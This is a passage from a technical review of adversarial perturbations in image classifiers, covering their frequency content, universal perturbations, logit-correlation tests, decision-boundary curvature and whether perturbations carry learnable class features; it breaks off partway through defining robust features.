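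Another of their experiments suggests that low frequencies matter more than high ones for the label. A network trained only on the lowest frequencies, within a radius of 4 in the Fourier spectrum, labelled 61.7% of intact test pictures correctly. A network trained only on the frequencies outside that radius labelled 20.0% correctly, and when larger low-frequency areas were removed, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The test is somewhat unfair to the networks trained without low frequencies, because the intact pictures contained strong low-frequency content that these networks had never seen, so high frequencies may carry more information than the scores suggest.

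Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested frequencies more directly in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They added a single wave to many photographs, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), Paul and Chen ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that high-frequency waves disrupted an ordinary ResNet-50 most easily. At the median frequency, the ResNet's error rate was 40.4%, compared with 7.6% for a vision transformer, but the transformer had been pretrained on a larger dataset, which could explain some of the difference.

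A network's weakness to a wave that is the same for every photograph doesn't show which frequencies an attack will use, because an attacker chooses the phase and combination of waves to suit each photograph. A network could tolerate any single low-frequency wave and still fail when an attacker combines several.

### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that attacks restricted to low frequencies succeed, so perturbations don't have to be high-frequency. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are abundant among low-frequency patterns.

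Restricting an attack to certain frequencies also leaves fewer combinations to search, which could make it more effective whichever frequencies it keeps. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two explanations by varying which frequencies the attack could use. Against the top defences from a 2017 competition, restricting the attack helped only when it kept the low frequencies. Defences based on adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended models. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences' apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies.

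These results establish that low-frequency perturbations exist and work, but not that an unrestricted attack would choose them. The defences had presumably learned to resist the perturbations that ordinary attacks produce, so their weakness at low frequencies suggests that the attacks used in training had concentrated elsewhere. (Low-frequency perturbations also have a practical drawback: people could see them at the competition's budget of 16 out of 255.)

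### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

Maiya and colleagues argued that the frequencies perturbations use depend on the dataset, so perturbations are neither high-frequency nor low-frequency in general. They compared CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide.

They first measured what they call perturbation gradients. During a PGD attack, they computed how much a small change in each value of the perturbation would alter the network's highest logit. They then applied the DCT to this gradient and averaged the result over the validation images. A large value at some frequency means adding a faint wave of that frequency would strongly affect the logit.

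In Maiya and colleagues' averages, the largest values for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them towards low ones. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the largest values were at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which concentrated them further. The researchers adjusted the contrast of these averages for display, so their pictures show which frequencies matter more but not by how much.

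Next they attacked the networks at one frequency at a time, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 63 (highest). At each step of PGD, they transformed the gradient with the DCT, set all but the chosen frequency to zero, and transformed it back before updating the image. Lower accuracy under this attack means a network is more vulnerable at that frequency. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On the two ImageNet datasets, adversarial training made the networks more robust at all frequencies but didn't change the overall pattern across frequencies.

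They also trained networks on pictures with some frequencies removed and tested the networks on intact pictures. They divided the 64 frequencies into four equal bands and tried nine removal rates for each band, training 36 networks per dataset. Removing 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

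These figures probably mean that CIFAR-10 networks, unlike ImageNet networks, can make do with the other bands when low frequencies are scarce. They don't mean that low frequencies are useless on CIFAR-10. The removed frequencies were chosen at random, so the networks still saw a tenth of the lowest band, and Wang and colleagues found that low frequencies alone were enough to label most pictures.

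Image size could explain the difference between datasets. If a dog's head takes up a quarter of an image's width, it is 8 pixels wide in a CIFAR-10 image and 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel ImageNet image. A wave with one light stripe as wide as the head has an eighth of the highest possible frequency in the CIFAR-10 image, but only a fifty-sixth in the ImageNet image. The same part of an object therefore falls into a lower frequency band when the image has more pixels. Maiya and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, and they report that the pattern stayed similar. This makes image size unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they don't identify which other property of the datasets is responsible. They also found the pattern with VGG-16 and with L2 attacks.

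Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, also used the Fourier transform of the input gradient. They agree that the dataset matters, but found that the training method and network design also matter. The effect of adversarial training is consistent across studies. For example, *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that perturbations from an adversarially trained ImageNet model contained more low-frequency energy than those from an ordinary one.

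Maiya and colleagues also varied the weights of low and high frequencies in the perturbations used for adversarial training. On the ImageNet datasets, giving more weight to low frequencies generally made the networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, although robustness on ImageNet itself fell steeply when low frequencies had 90% of the weight. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose and then fell sharply as low frequencies gained weight, as one would expect if those networks were also vulnerable at high frequencies.

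### How the method shapes the spectrum

Recent measurements on ImageNet appear to contradict this. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations had relatively little energy at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. But they summed the energy of all waves of similar spacing, and by this measure the energy of static also rises with frequency.

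Both results can be true of the same perturbation. If each wave at 56 cycles per image has half the energy of each wave at 14 cycles, the total energy near 56 cycles is still about twice as large, because there are about four times as many waves there. A graph of total energy would then rise with frequency even though the individual waves get weaker.

Other studies measure perturbations relative to the photograph. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) split original and altered pictures into frequency bands and measured their similarity in each band. When they used only two bands, the high one had changed more, but static would have the same effect because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. When they split the bands further, one of the two that changed most lay between about an eighth and a quarter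 of the highest frequency. Photographs are fairly strong in that range, so this is better evidence that the attack favoured those frequencies.

The attack also affects the spectrum, especially if it reduces the gradient to its signs. For example, suppose the gradient along a row of pixels is a slow sine wave. FGSM turns it into a square wave, which is $+\epsilon$ for half of each cycle and $-\epsilon$ for the other half. A square wave of height 1 is a sum of sine waves:

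$$\mathrm{sign}(\sin t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin t + \frac{\sin 3t}{3} + \frac{\sin 5t}{5} + \dots\right)$$

The energy of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude, so the original frequency has $(4/\pi)^2/2 = 8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the total. The other 19% is at higher frequencies, including 9% at three times the original frequency and 3% at five times. The gradient had no energy at these higher frequencies, which come from the hard edges that the sign step creates.

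Real gradients are less regular than a sine wave. If their values follow a bell curve and neighbouring pixels have correlation $\rho$, the signs of those pixels have correlation $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$. A smooth gradient with a correlation of 0.9 therefore becomes a sign pattern with a correlation of 0.71, which looks grainier.

Part of the "noise" in a perturbation therefore comes from the L-infinity budget rather than the network, but most of the fine grain is probably already in the gradient. L2 attacks have no sign step, yet Maiya and colleagues found no different pattern when they used one. Shao and colleagues also found very similar spectra for L2 PGD, L-infinity PGD and FGSM.

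Some attacks produce smooth perturbations by design. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters a compressed code, from which the decoder of an image generator rebuilds the picture. The resulting perturbations have their energy concentrated close to zero frequency, while two attacks that change pixels directly spread theirs more widely. The concentration arises because the decoder turns most changes to the code into broad patterns, so the spectrum is better evidence about the decoder than about the network under attack.

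### Vision transformers

Most early measurements used convolutional networks. Vision transformers combine information from the whole image starting in their first layer, so they may rely on different frequencies.

Paul and Chen used DeepFool to compute perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The perturbations' energy was mainly at low frequencies for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and BiT, but was spread over almost the whole spectrum for the transformer. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found nearly the opposite with an attack on the phases of an image's frequency components. This attack mostly changed high frequencies when it targeted ResNet-50, and low frequencies when it targeted the other models, including transformers.

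Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, measured which frequencies in a perturbation cause errors, rather than which contain most of its energy. They removed the high frequencies from adversarial examples and then gradually restored them. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks' accuracy rose to about 40% as the object became clearer, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned. Transformers' accuracy began to fall earlier, at low and middle frequencies.

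| Study | What it measured | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Chen | Energy of DeepFool perturbations | Low frequencies | Almost the whole spectrum |
| *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* | Changes made by an attack on phases | High frequencies | Low frequencies |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy as frequencies are restored | Middle and high frequencies | Low and middle frequencies |

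The choice of dataset may partly explain why results for convolutional networks differ. Paul and Chen found low frequencies on ImageNet, while Chen and colleagues found higher ones on CIFAR-10. But Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Tiny ImageNet, and the attack on phases also used high frequencies against ResNet-50, so the dataset can't explain all of the difference.

For transformers, the results of Paul and Chen and of Chen and colleagues are compatible, because a perturbation can have energy at every frequency but do most of its damage at the lower ones. A weakness of the filtering test is that it blurs the object as well as the perturbation. If a convolutional network already can't recognise a heavily blurred picture, a low-frequency perturbation can't reduce its accuracy further. Transformers may simply cope better with blur, which would make the damage visible in more heavily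 blurred pictures.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They combined the low frequencies of an adversarial example with the high frequencies of the original photograph, which kept the picture sharp. As they took more of the frequencies from the adversarial example, a ResNet-18's accuracy gradually fell. The same test on transformers would show whether their weakness at low frequencies is real.

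*TESSER* (2025) computes perturbations on transformers, using an added term to make the perturbations smoother. It reports that about 45% to 47% of their energy was still at high frequencies. But the calculation uses the logarithm of the amplitudes, which makes weak frequencies count for much more, so the true share could be far smaller.

### Does the spectrum explain robustness?

Perturbations for robust models have more low-frequency energy, so relying on low frequencies might make these models robust. Shao and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained both to label photographs and to match brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures. Networks that matched later stages of human visual processing were more robust than networks that matched earlier stages.

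They used the spectrum of each network's perturbations to estimate which frequencies it relied on. The more robust networks had more perturbation energy below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation with robustness 0.87) and between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98), a band that earlier research had found to be critical for human object recognition. They had less energy between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67) and between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81), so the correlation didn't rise or fall steadily with frequency.

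Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside a chosen band, so that only that band could help the networks recognise the object. The spectra of the perturbations shifted as intended. But networks trained to rely on the human band became less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Networks trained to rely on low frequencies were at best slightly more robust, although their spectra had shifted much further than those of the networks matched to brain activity. Networks trained to rely on both bands were also less robust than ordinarily trained networks.

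A shift towards low frequencies therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of robustness, not its cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that training a network on a frequency band teaches it which frequencies to use but not which features to look for in them. Similarly, a perturbation's amplitude spectrum shows how strong each frequency is but omits the phases, which determine where the waves combine into edges, so two perturbations with the same spectrum can look completely different.

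### Structure that the spectrum leaves out

A single changed pixel has equal energy at every frequency, as static does on average. Since a spectrum can't be used to tell them apart, researchers also study how a perturbation is arranged across the pixels.

One approach is singular value decomposition (SVD), which treats the perturbation as a table of numbers and splits it into patterns, each made by multiplying one column of values by one row of values. The number of patterns needed to rebuild the table is its rank. A fine checkerboard has the highest possible frequency but a rank of only 1, because every row is the same alternating pattern or its inverse. Random static in a 224 by 224 table has a rank of 224, and even its strongest pattern holds only about 2% of the energy. Low rank therefore indicates regularity, which is different from low frequency.

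Taking the sign of the gradient can also disturb this low-rank structure. For example, a gradient whose values rise evenly along the image's diagonal has rank 2. Its signs form two triangles separated by a sharp edge, and the matrix of signs has full rank, although a few patterns still account for most of its energy.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. In photographs, the leading patterns are mainly broad shading, so a perturbation that lies mostly in the later ones will look fine-grained. Maiya and colleagues credit Jere and colleagues with a preliminary PCA study of adversarial examples in 2019 and a more nuanced study using singular value decomposition (SVD) in 2020. Low rank or a strong leading component would not make a perturbation recognisable, as the checkerboard shows.

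The budget also affects how the changes are arranged across the image. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. If the loss were linear, the best attack would change the pixel value with the largest gradient until it reached its limit, then move on to the next. L1 attacks therefore tend to produce scattered dots, whereas L-infinity attacks cover the whole image.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured this using the effective support:

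$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

A perturbation that changes $k$ values by the same amount has an effective support of $k$. For a standard L1 attack, the median effective support was about 37 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and 215 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet image. The largest single change in the ImageNet images was typically 46% of the full range.

They then ran the attacks with the same L1 budget but limited how much any one value could change. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and a limit of 4 out of 255, the effective support rose to about 1,770 values, and the attack kept 95% of its success rate. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, including a vision transformer, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success with limits of 32 out of 255 or less.

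The dots therefore appear mostly because the attack is free to make large changes. More spread-out perturbations can fool the networks just as well, but only if the attack takes the limit into account from the start. When Shirian and colleagues computed ordinary L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 and cut off the large changes afterwards, the success rate of one attack fell to 3.8%, compared with about 92% when the attack worked within the limit throughout.

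Adversarially trained models were less consistent. For one robust transformer trained against L-infinity attacks, every tested limit reduced the success of the main L1 attack by more than 5%. L-infinity training trains a model to resist small changes spread over many pixels, so an attacker may have to rely on a few large changes.

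## Does a classifier read a perturbation on its own as an image?

A spectrum describes a perturbation's pixels but not how a classifier responds to them. A pattern that looks like static to people could produce logits similar to those for a photograph of a sea lion. Universal perturbations are the best candidates for this, because a single pattern that works on most photographs can't depend on the details of any one of them.

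### One pattern for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation $v$ by two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \Pr_x\big(\hat k(x+v) \ne \hat k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat k(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$, and $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their labels.

Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the pattern doesn't already change a photograph's label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that does. The algorithm adds this change to the pattern and brings the result back within the budget. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes enough labels.

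Patterns computed from 10,000 training photographs, with an L-infinity norm of at most 10, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 photographs, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of labels. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks.

When amplified, universal perturbations look like repeating textures rather than static. Shuffling the training photographs produced five patterns for GoogLeNet that look alike, but their cosine similarities were at most 0.1. Textures that look alike can easily have low cosine similarity. For example, shifting regular stripes by a quarter of their spacing produces a pattern that looks the same but has a similarity of zero with the original.

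Each network also has many such patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network VGG-F further on photographs altered with ten of them, and a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure didn't help.

For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that most of its altered photographs received. On GoogLeNet, that label was one of the same few for most classes, although the algorithm hadn't aimed at any label. One possible reason is that the network responds to the pattern itself as if it were an example of one of those few labels.

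### Comparing three sets of logits

The logit test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* examines this directly. It uses the Pearson correlation to compare the logits for the photograph, $L_a$, and for the perturbation, $L_b$, with those for their sum, $L_c$:

$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\sum_i (L_{a,i}-\bar L_a)(L_{c,i}-\bar L_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (L_{a,i}-\bar L_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (L_{c,i}-\bar L_c)^2}}$$

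A bar marks the average of a list. The result is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, suppose a network with four classes gives logits of (6, 2, 0, 4) for the photograph, (0, 0, 2, 6) for the perturbation and (1, 0, 2, 7) for the sum. Subtracting each list's average leaves (3, −1, −3, 1), (−2, −2, 0, 4) and (−1.5, −2.5, −0.5, 4.5). The perturbation's correlation with the sum is 26/√(24 × 29), or 0.99, and the photograph's is 4/√(20 × 29), or 0.17.

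In a linear network without a constant term, the logits for the photograph and the perturbation would add up to (6, 2, 2, 10). This sum correlates 0.74 with the perturbation's logits and 0.67 with the photograph's, so both would still influence the output. In the example, adding the perturbation also suppresses most of the network's response to the photograph.

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues summed 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs and classified each sum with VGG-19. Of these sums, 445 received the same label as one of their two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The other 555 received a label that neither photograph had. So when the sum keeps one photograph's label, the correlation usually identifies which one, but it can't predict the label in general.

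They also measured a baseline with noise that doesn't fool the network. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale to the photograph, the logits for the sum correlated 0.91 with those for the photograph alone and had little correlation with those for the noise alone.

### Universal and image-dependent perturbations

The main experiments used VGG-19 and a single photograph. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) repeats them with three more photographs, each on a different network. The first number in each table cell is the photograph's correlation with the sum, and the second is the perturbation's.

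| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97, 0.21 | 0.97, 0.24 | 0.92, 0.56 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14, 0.84 | −0.04, 0.76 | 0.25, 0.62 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06, 0.95 | −0.12, 0.91 | 0.10, 0.89 |
| Image-dependent, untargeted | 0.95, −0.01 | 0.94, −0.11 | 0.98, 0.06 |
| Image-dependent, targeted | 0.62, 0.25 | 0.69, 0.17 | 0.42, 0.37 |

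The universal perturbations dominated the result on all three networks, most strongly when they were targeted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that photographs behave like noise relative to them, which reverses the usual description. Image-dependent perturbations, which Zhang and colleagues describe as noise-like on their own, gave the opposite result.

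The conclusion about targeted universal perturbations is well supported. The network assigned the target label at least 99.99% confidence in all three cases, and the photograph had almost no effect on the logits.

The untargeted universal perturbations are less like pictures of something. The top label for the sum had a probability of only 6% to 16%. Correlation ignores the overall size of the logits, so a low-confidence response to a texture can score nearly as high as a confident response to an object.

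Calling the image-dependent perturbations "noise" is misleading. The untargeted ones changed the predicted label from lorikeet to macaw, from space shuttle to airliner, and from water tower to beacon. An attack can make such a change by reordering a few of the highest logits without changing the rest. In the four-class example, changing the photograph's logits from (6, 2, 0, 4) to (4.9, 2, 0, 5.1) changes the label, but the new logits still have a correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. Any attack that stops soon after the label changes will leave the logits highly correlated with the photograph's, whatever its perturbation contains.

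The attacks in the targeted comparison also differed in strength. The image-dependent perturbations gave their target a probability of only 7% to 12%. On AlexNet, the photograph and the perturbation scored almost the same (0.42 and 0.37), and plain noise scored higher than the perturbation (0.56). A stronger attack might have shifted these numbers towards the perturbation.

Judging by the plots' axes, image-dependent perturbations on their own also produced much larger logits than Gaussian noise did, reaching about 50 on VGG-19 compared with about 4 for noise. So the network responds strongly to the isolated perturbation, but this response mostly disappears when the photograph is present. Ilyas and colleagues found that a new network can also learn classes from image-dependent perturbations, which would be impossible if the perturbations were noise.

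Universal perturbations don't always dominate. Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph of a pineapple, and VGG-19 still gave the photograph its original label. The correlation was 0.85 for the pineapple and 0.28 for the perturbation. The pineapple photograph also dominated a photograph of a jeep, so some photographs apparently contain features strong enough to outweigh almost anything added to them.

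### Perturbations made from unrelated photographs

If photographs act only as noise when combined with a universal perturbation, an attacker shouldn't need the network's training photographs to compute one. Zhang and colleagues tested this using other photographs, from COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes such as rooms and landscapes.

Their method starts with a blank pattern $v$. At each of 1,000 steps, it adds the pattern to 32 photographs and computes a loss for the target class $t$:

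$$L = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x+v) - z_t(x+v),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The loss falls as the target's logit $z_t$ rises above the highest other logit, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa = 10$. It uses the other logits only to measure the lead, so each step is chosen to raise the target's logit, regardless of its effect on the others. The method then rescales the pattern to the budget of 10.

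Unrelated photographs worked nearly as well as ImageNet ones. On average over eight target classes, patterns made with COCO caused ResNet-152 to assign the target label to 65.7% of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 66.3% for patterns made with ImageNet. The figure was 62.5% for Places365, the stricter test because it consists of scenes. The gap was sometimes much larger. On VGG-19, the pattern for "fig" reached 74.4% when made with ImageNet but only 24.3% when made with Places365.

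The number of photographs also matters. On VGG-16, ten ImageNet photographs gave a success rate of 66.0%, while ten from Places365 gave 0.7%. With 1,000 photographs, both collections gave about 82%. Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore holds for large collections, whose peculiarities average out, but when there are only a few photographs, they can strongly affect the pattern.

Gaussian noise also can't replace photographs as the background. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, VGG-19 labelled 0.0% of photographs "sea lion" after the pattern for that label was added. The network labelled the pattern itself "zebra", perhaps because of its stripes. With a plain white background, the network labelled the resulting pattern "sea lion" when given the pattern alone, but gave that label to only 0.1% of photographs after the pattern was added.

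The white-background result is relevant to whether a perturbation is image-like. A network can classify a pattern on its own as a sea lion even if adding the pattern to other photographs doesn't make the network classify them as sea lions. To change how the network classifies a photograph, the pattern must also work when mixed with the photograph's edges and textures, and the method apparently learns this only from backgrounds that contain them.

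Zhang and colleagues see sea lion-like shapes in the patterns that target "sea lion", and shapes related to the target class in most of the others. But they printed the patterns next to the class names and didn't test whether people could identify them. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) similarly reports that directly optimised perturbations targeting "goose" contained fine patterns related to the class, mainly near their borders.

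Other networks mostly don't recognise these patterns. A pattern made on VGG-19 to produce the label "sea lion" did so for 75.6% of photographs on VGG-19 and 44.5% on the closely related VGG-16, but only 0.01% on ResNet-152. It still changed 35.4% of ResNet-152's labels, so it disrupted that network's classifications but almost never produced the intended class. All three networks can recognise a photograph of a sea lion, so the pattern contains something much more specific to VGG-19 than a picture of the animal.

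### Curved boundaries

Before Zhang and colleagues proposed that universal perturbations contain features, researchers explained these perturbations by the geometry of the boundaries between labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of labels on CaffeNet, while a random pattern of the same norm changed 10%. If the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, no single pattern could change many more labels than a random one.

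"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest perturbation that reaches a decision boundary for each of many photographs, then looked for patterns these perturbations shared. A random combination of the 100 strongest shared patterns changed the classifier's label for nearly 38% of new photographs. So the boundaries near different photographs share some directions, and the paper's algorithm finds an especially effective combination of them.

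*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) adds that the boundary curves towards many photographs in the same directions. To see why this matters, suppose a photograph is 1 unit from the boundary and we move it at right angles to the shortest route there. If the boundary is flat, we never reach it. If the boundary is a circle of radius $R$ with the photograph inside, we reach it after $\sqrt{2R-1}$ units, which is about 10 for a radius of 50 and 3 for a radius of 5. Moving in the opposite direction works equally well, because the circle curves round on both sides.

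Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected these curved directions to classes. For each class, they moved images to its boundary, measured how the boundary curved there and averaged the results to find the most curved directions. Adding a pattern along one of the "frog" directions to CIFAR-10 images made a network label almost any of them "frog", including a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes. Subtracting the pattern had much the same effect.

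These patterns also help the network to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the parts of the images that lay along a relatively small number of the most curved directions, the networks often kept most of their accuracy. Yet the patterns have no clear visual connection with their classes, so a pattern can push a network strongly towards the class "frog" without clearly resembling a frog.

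Zhang and colleagues argue that their explanation doesn't need curvature, since their method uses only gradients and still works with unrelated photographs. But a method can find curved directions without measuring curvature. Jetley and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, concentrated on the same directions their own analysis had identified. The two explanations may describe the same patterns, one in terms of the boundary's shape and the other in terms of the network's output.

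Reversing light and dark in a perturbation could test whether it works because of a curved decision boundary or because it contains something more like a picture. In the first case, the negative of a pattern for "sea lion" should also make the classifier label photographs as sea lions. In the second, the negative should have a weaker effect. Textures are a difficult case for this test because the negative of evenly spaced stripes is the same stripes shifted by half their spacing.

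### Edges and textures without a class

Some universal perturbations succeed although nobody computed them for any class. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, set out to disturb one hidden layer of a network as much as possible. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in layer $i$ is roughly $J_i(x)\,\delta$, where the Jacobian matrix $J_i(x)$ lists how much each of the layer's outputs depends on each pixel value. They looked for the pattern with the largest total effect over a batch of photographs:

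$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty = \epsilon}\; \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q$$

The exponent $q$ controls how much the largest changes count, and was mostly set to 10. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobian matrices, and calculating it requires no labels.

With 64 photographs and a budget of 10, a pattern computed from an early layer of VGG-19 changed 60% of labels on the 50,000 validation photographs. The best patterns for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 changed 52% and 44%. Early layers generally gave better patterns than late ones. Several of the patterns closely resemble pictures that other researchers had made to activate an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet, so Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the attack floods the network with false edges. This would also explain why the patterns transfer, since different networks all learn to detect edges. (In *Sparse and Transferable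 Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), a related method limits the number of pixels that the perturbation may change.)

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, didn't use a network to make their patterns at all. They noticed that universal perturbations look like procedural noise, which graphics programs generate from a formula to imitate natural textures. Perlin noise varies smoothly and randomly across the image, and passing it through a sine function turns it into winding bands:

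$$G(x, y) = \sin\big(2\pi\phi\, S(x, y)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the smooth noise and $\phi$ controls how close together the bands are. The other texture, Gabor noise, consists of many small striped patches scattered over the image. Each kind of noise has only four settings.

They added 1,000 random patterns of each kind to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs and about 27% of those with random pixel changes of the full size. The typical Gabor pattern raised the error rate to 49.1%, the typical Perlin pattern to 57.7% and the best Perlin pattern to 73.2%. These rates include errors the network makes without an attack, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of changed labels in the other studies.

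Few of the patterns were strongly associated with any class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns and 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label applied to no more than about a tenth of the photographs. One Gabor pattern was an exception, with "window screen" accounting for 37.8% of the errors it caused in Inception v3. Another was almost as disruptive, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of the errors.

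Co and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations exploit combinations of low-level features, such as stripes and blobs, that many classes share. Their results and those of Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that "feature" has two meanings here. A targeted universal perturbation contains features that its network associates with one class, while an untargeted one may contain only edges and textures that overwhelm those in the photograph, which fits the low confidence Zhang and colleagues found in the resulting labels.

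### A comparison with hidden images

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, compared universal perturbations with a technique for hiding one picture in another. An encoder network turns a secret picture into a faint perturbation that can be added to any cover photograph, and a decoder network recovers the secret picture from the combined image. The perturbation looks like fine noise but contains an image, because the two networks have learned a code for hiding and recovering it.

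The recovered secret differed from the original by an average of 3.52 on the 0 to 255 scale when the decoder saw the altered cover, and by 1.98 when it saw the perturbation alone. When the encoder could adapt the perturbation to a particular cover, the decoder still recovered the secret from the altered cover but failed when given only the perturbation. Universal and image-dependent attacks differ in a closely similar way. The result also shows that a perturbation can encode a whole picture that the decoder can recover only when the cover is present, so an image-dependent perturbation that fails the logit test may still contain information.

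Zhang and colleagues think high frequencies explain both effects. In a simpler version of the task, the encoder could only divide the secret image's brightness by ten. The decoder then recovered the secret from the perturbation alone but not from an altered cover, presumably because it couldn't separate two images with similar frequencies. When the encoder could choose its own code, it learned to use fine patterns, which are easier to distinguish from the broad shading of a photograph. Recovery failed when the covers were random noise, which is strong at high frequencies.

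They found a similar preference in classifiers. When they added patterns of equal strength but different frequency to a photograph, the higher-frequency patterns influenced the logits more. Universal perturbations without low frequencies changed 92.3% of labels on VGG-16, almost the same as ordinary ones, and 78.4% on ResNet-152, where ordinary ones changed 86.7%.

Their conclusion that universal perturbations are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon goes further than this evidence. The filtered attack shows that low frequencies are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that low frequencies alone would fail. They measure frequency by the entropy of the Fourier spectrum, which is high when energy is spread over many waves. A fine regular checkerboard has all its energy in one wave, so it would score as low-frequency despite its high frequency. Co and colleagues also found that Gabor patterns with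 wider bands tended to cause more errors on every network they tested, although wide bands with sharp edges still contain some high frequencies.

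## Do perturbations carry class information that a new model can learn?

In the steganography experiments, the decoder could recover the hidden picture because it had been trained together with the encoder. A new network that learns from adversarial perturbations is not trained together with the model used to generate them. If it can recognise ordinary photographs, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues reported that new networks can do this, and researchers have since argued about what the patterns are and how many perturbations contain them.

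### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They consider two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature $f$ is $\rho$-useful, for some positive $\rho$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

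It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some positive $\gamma$, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

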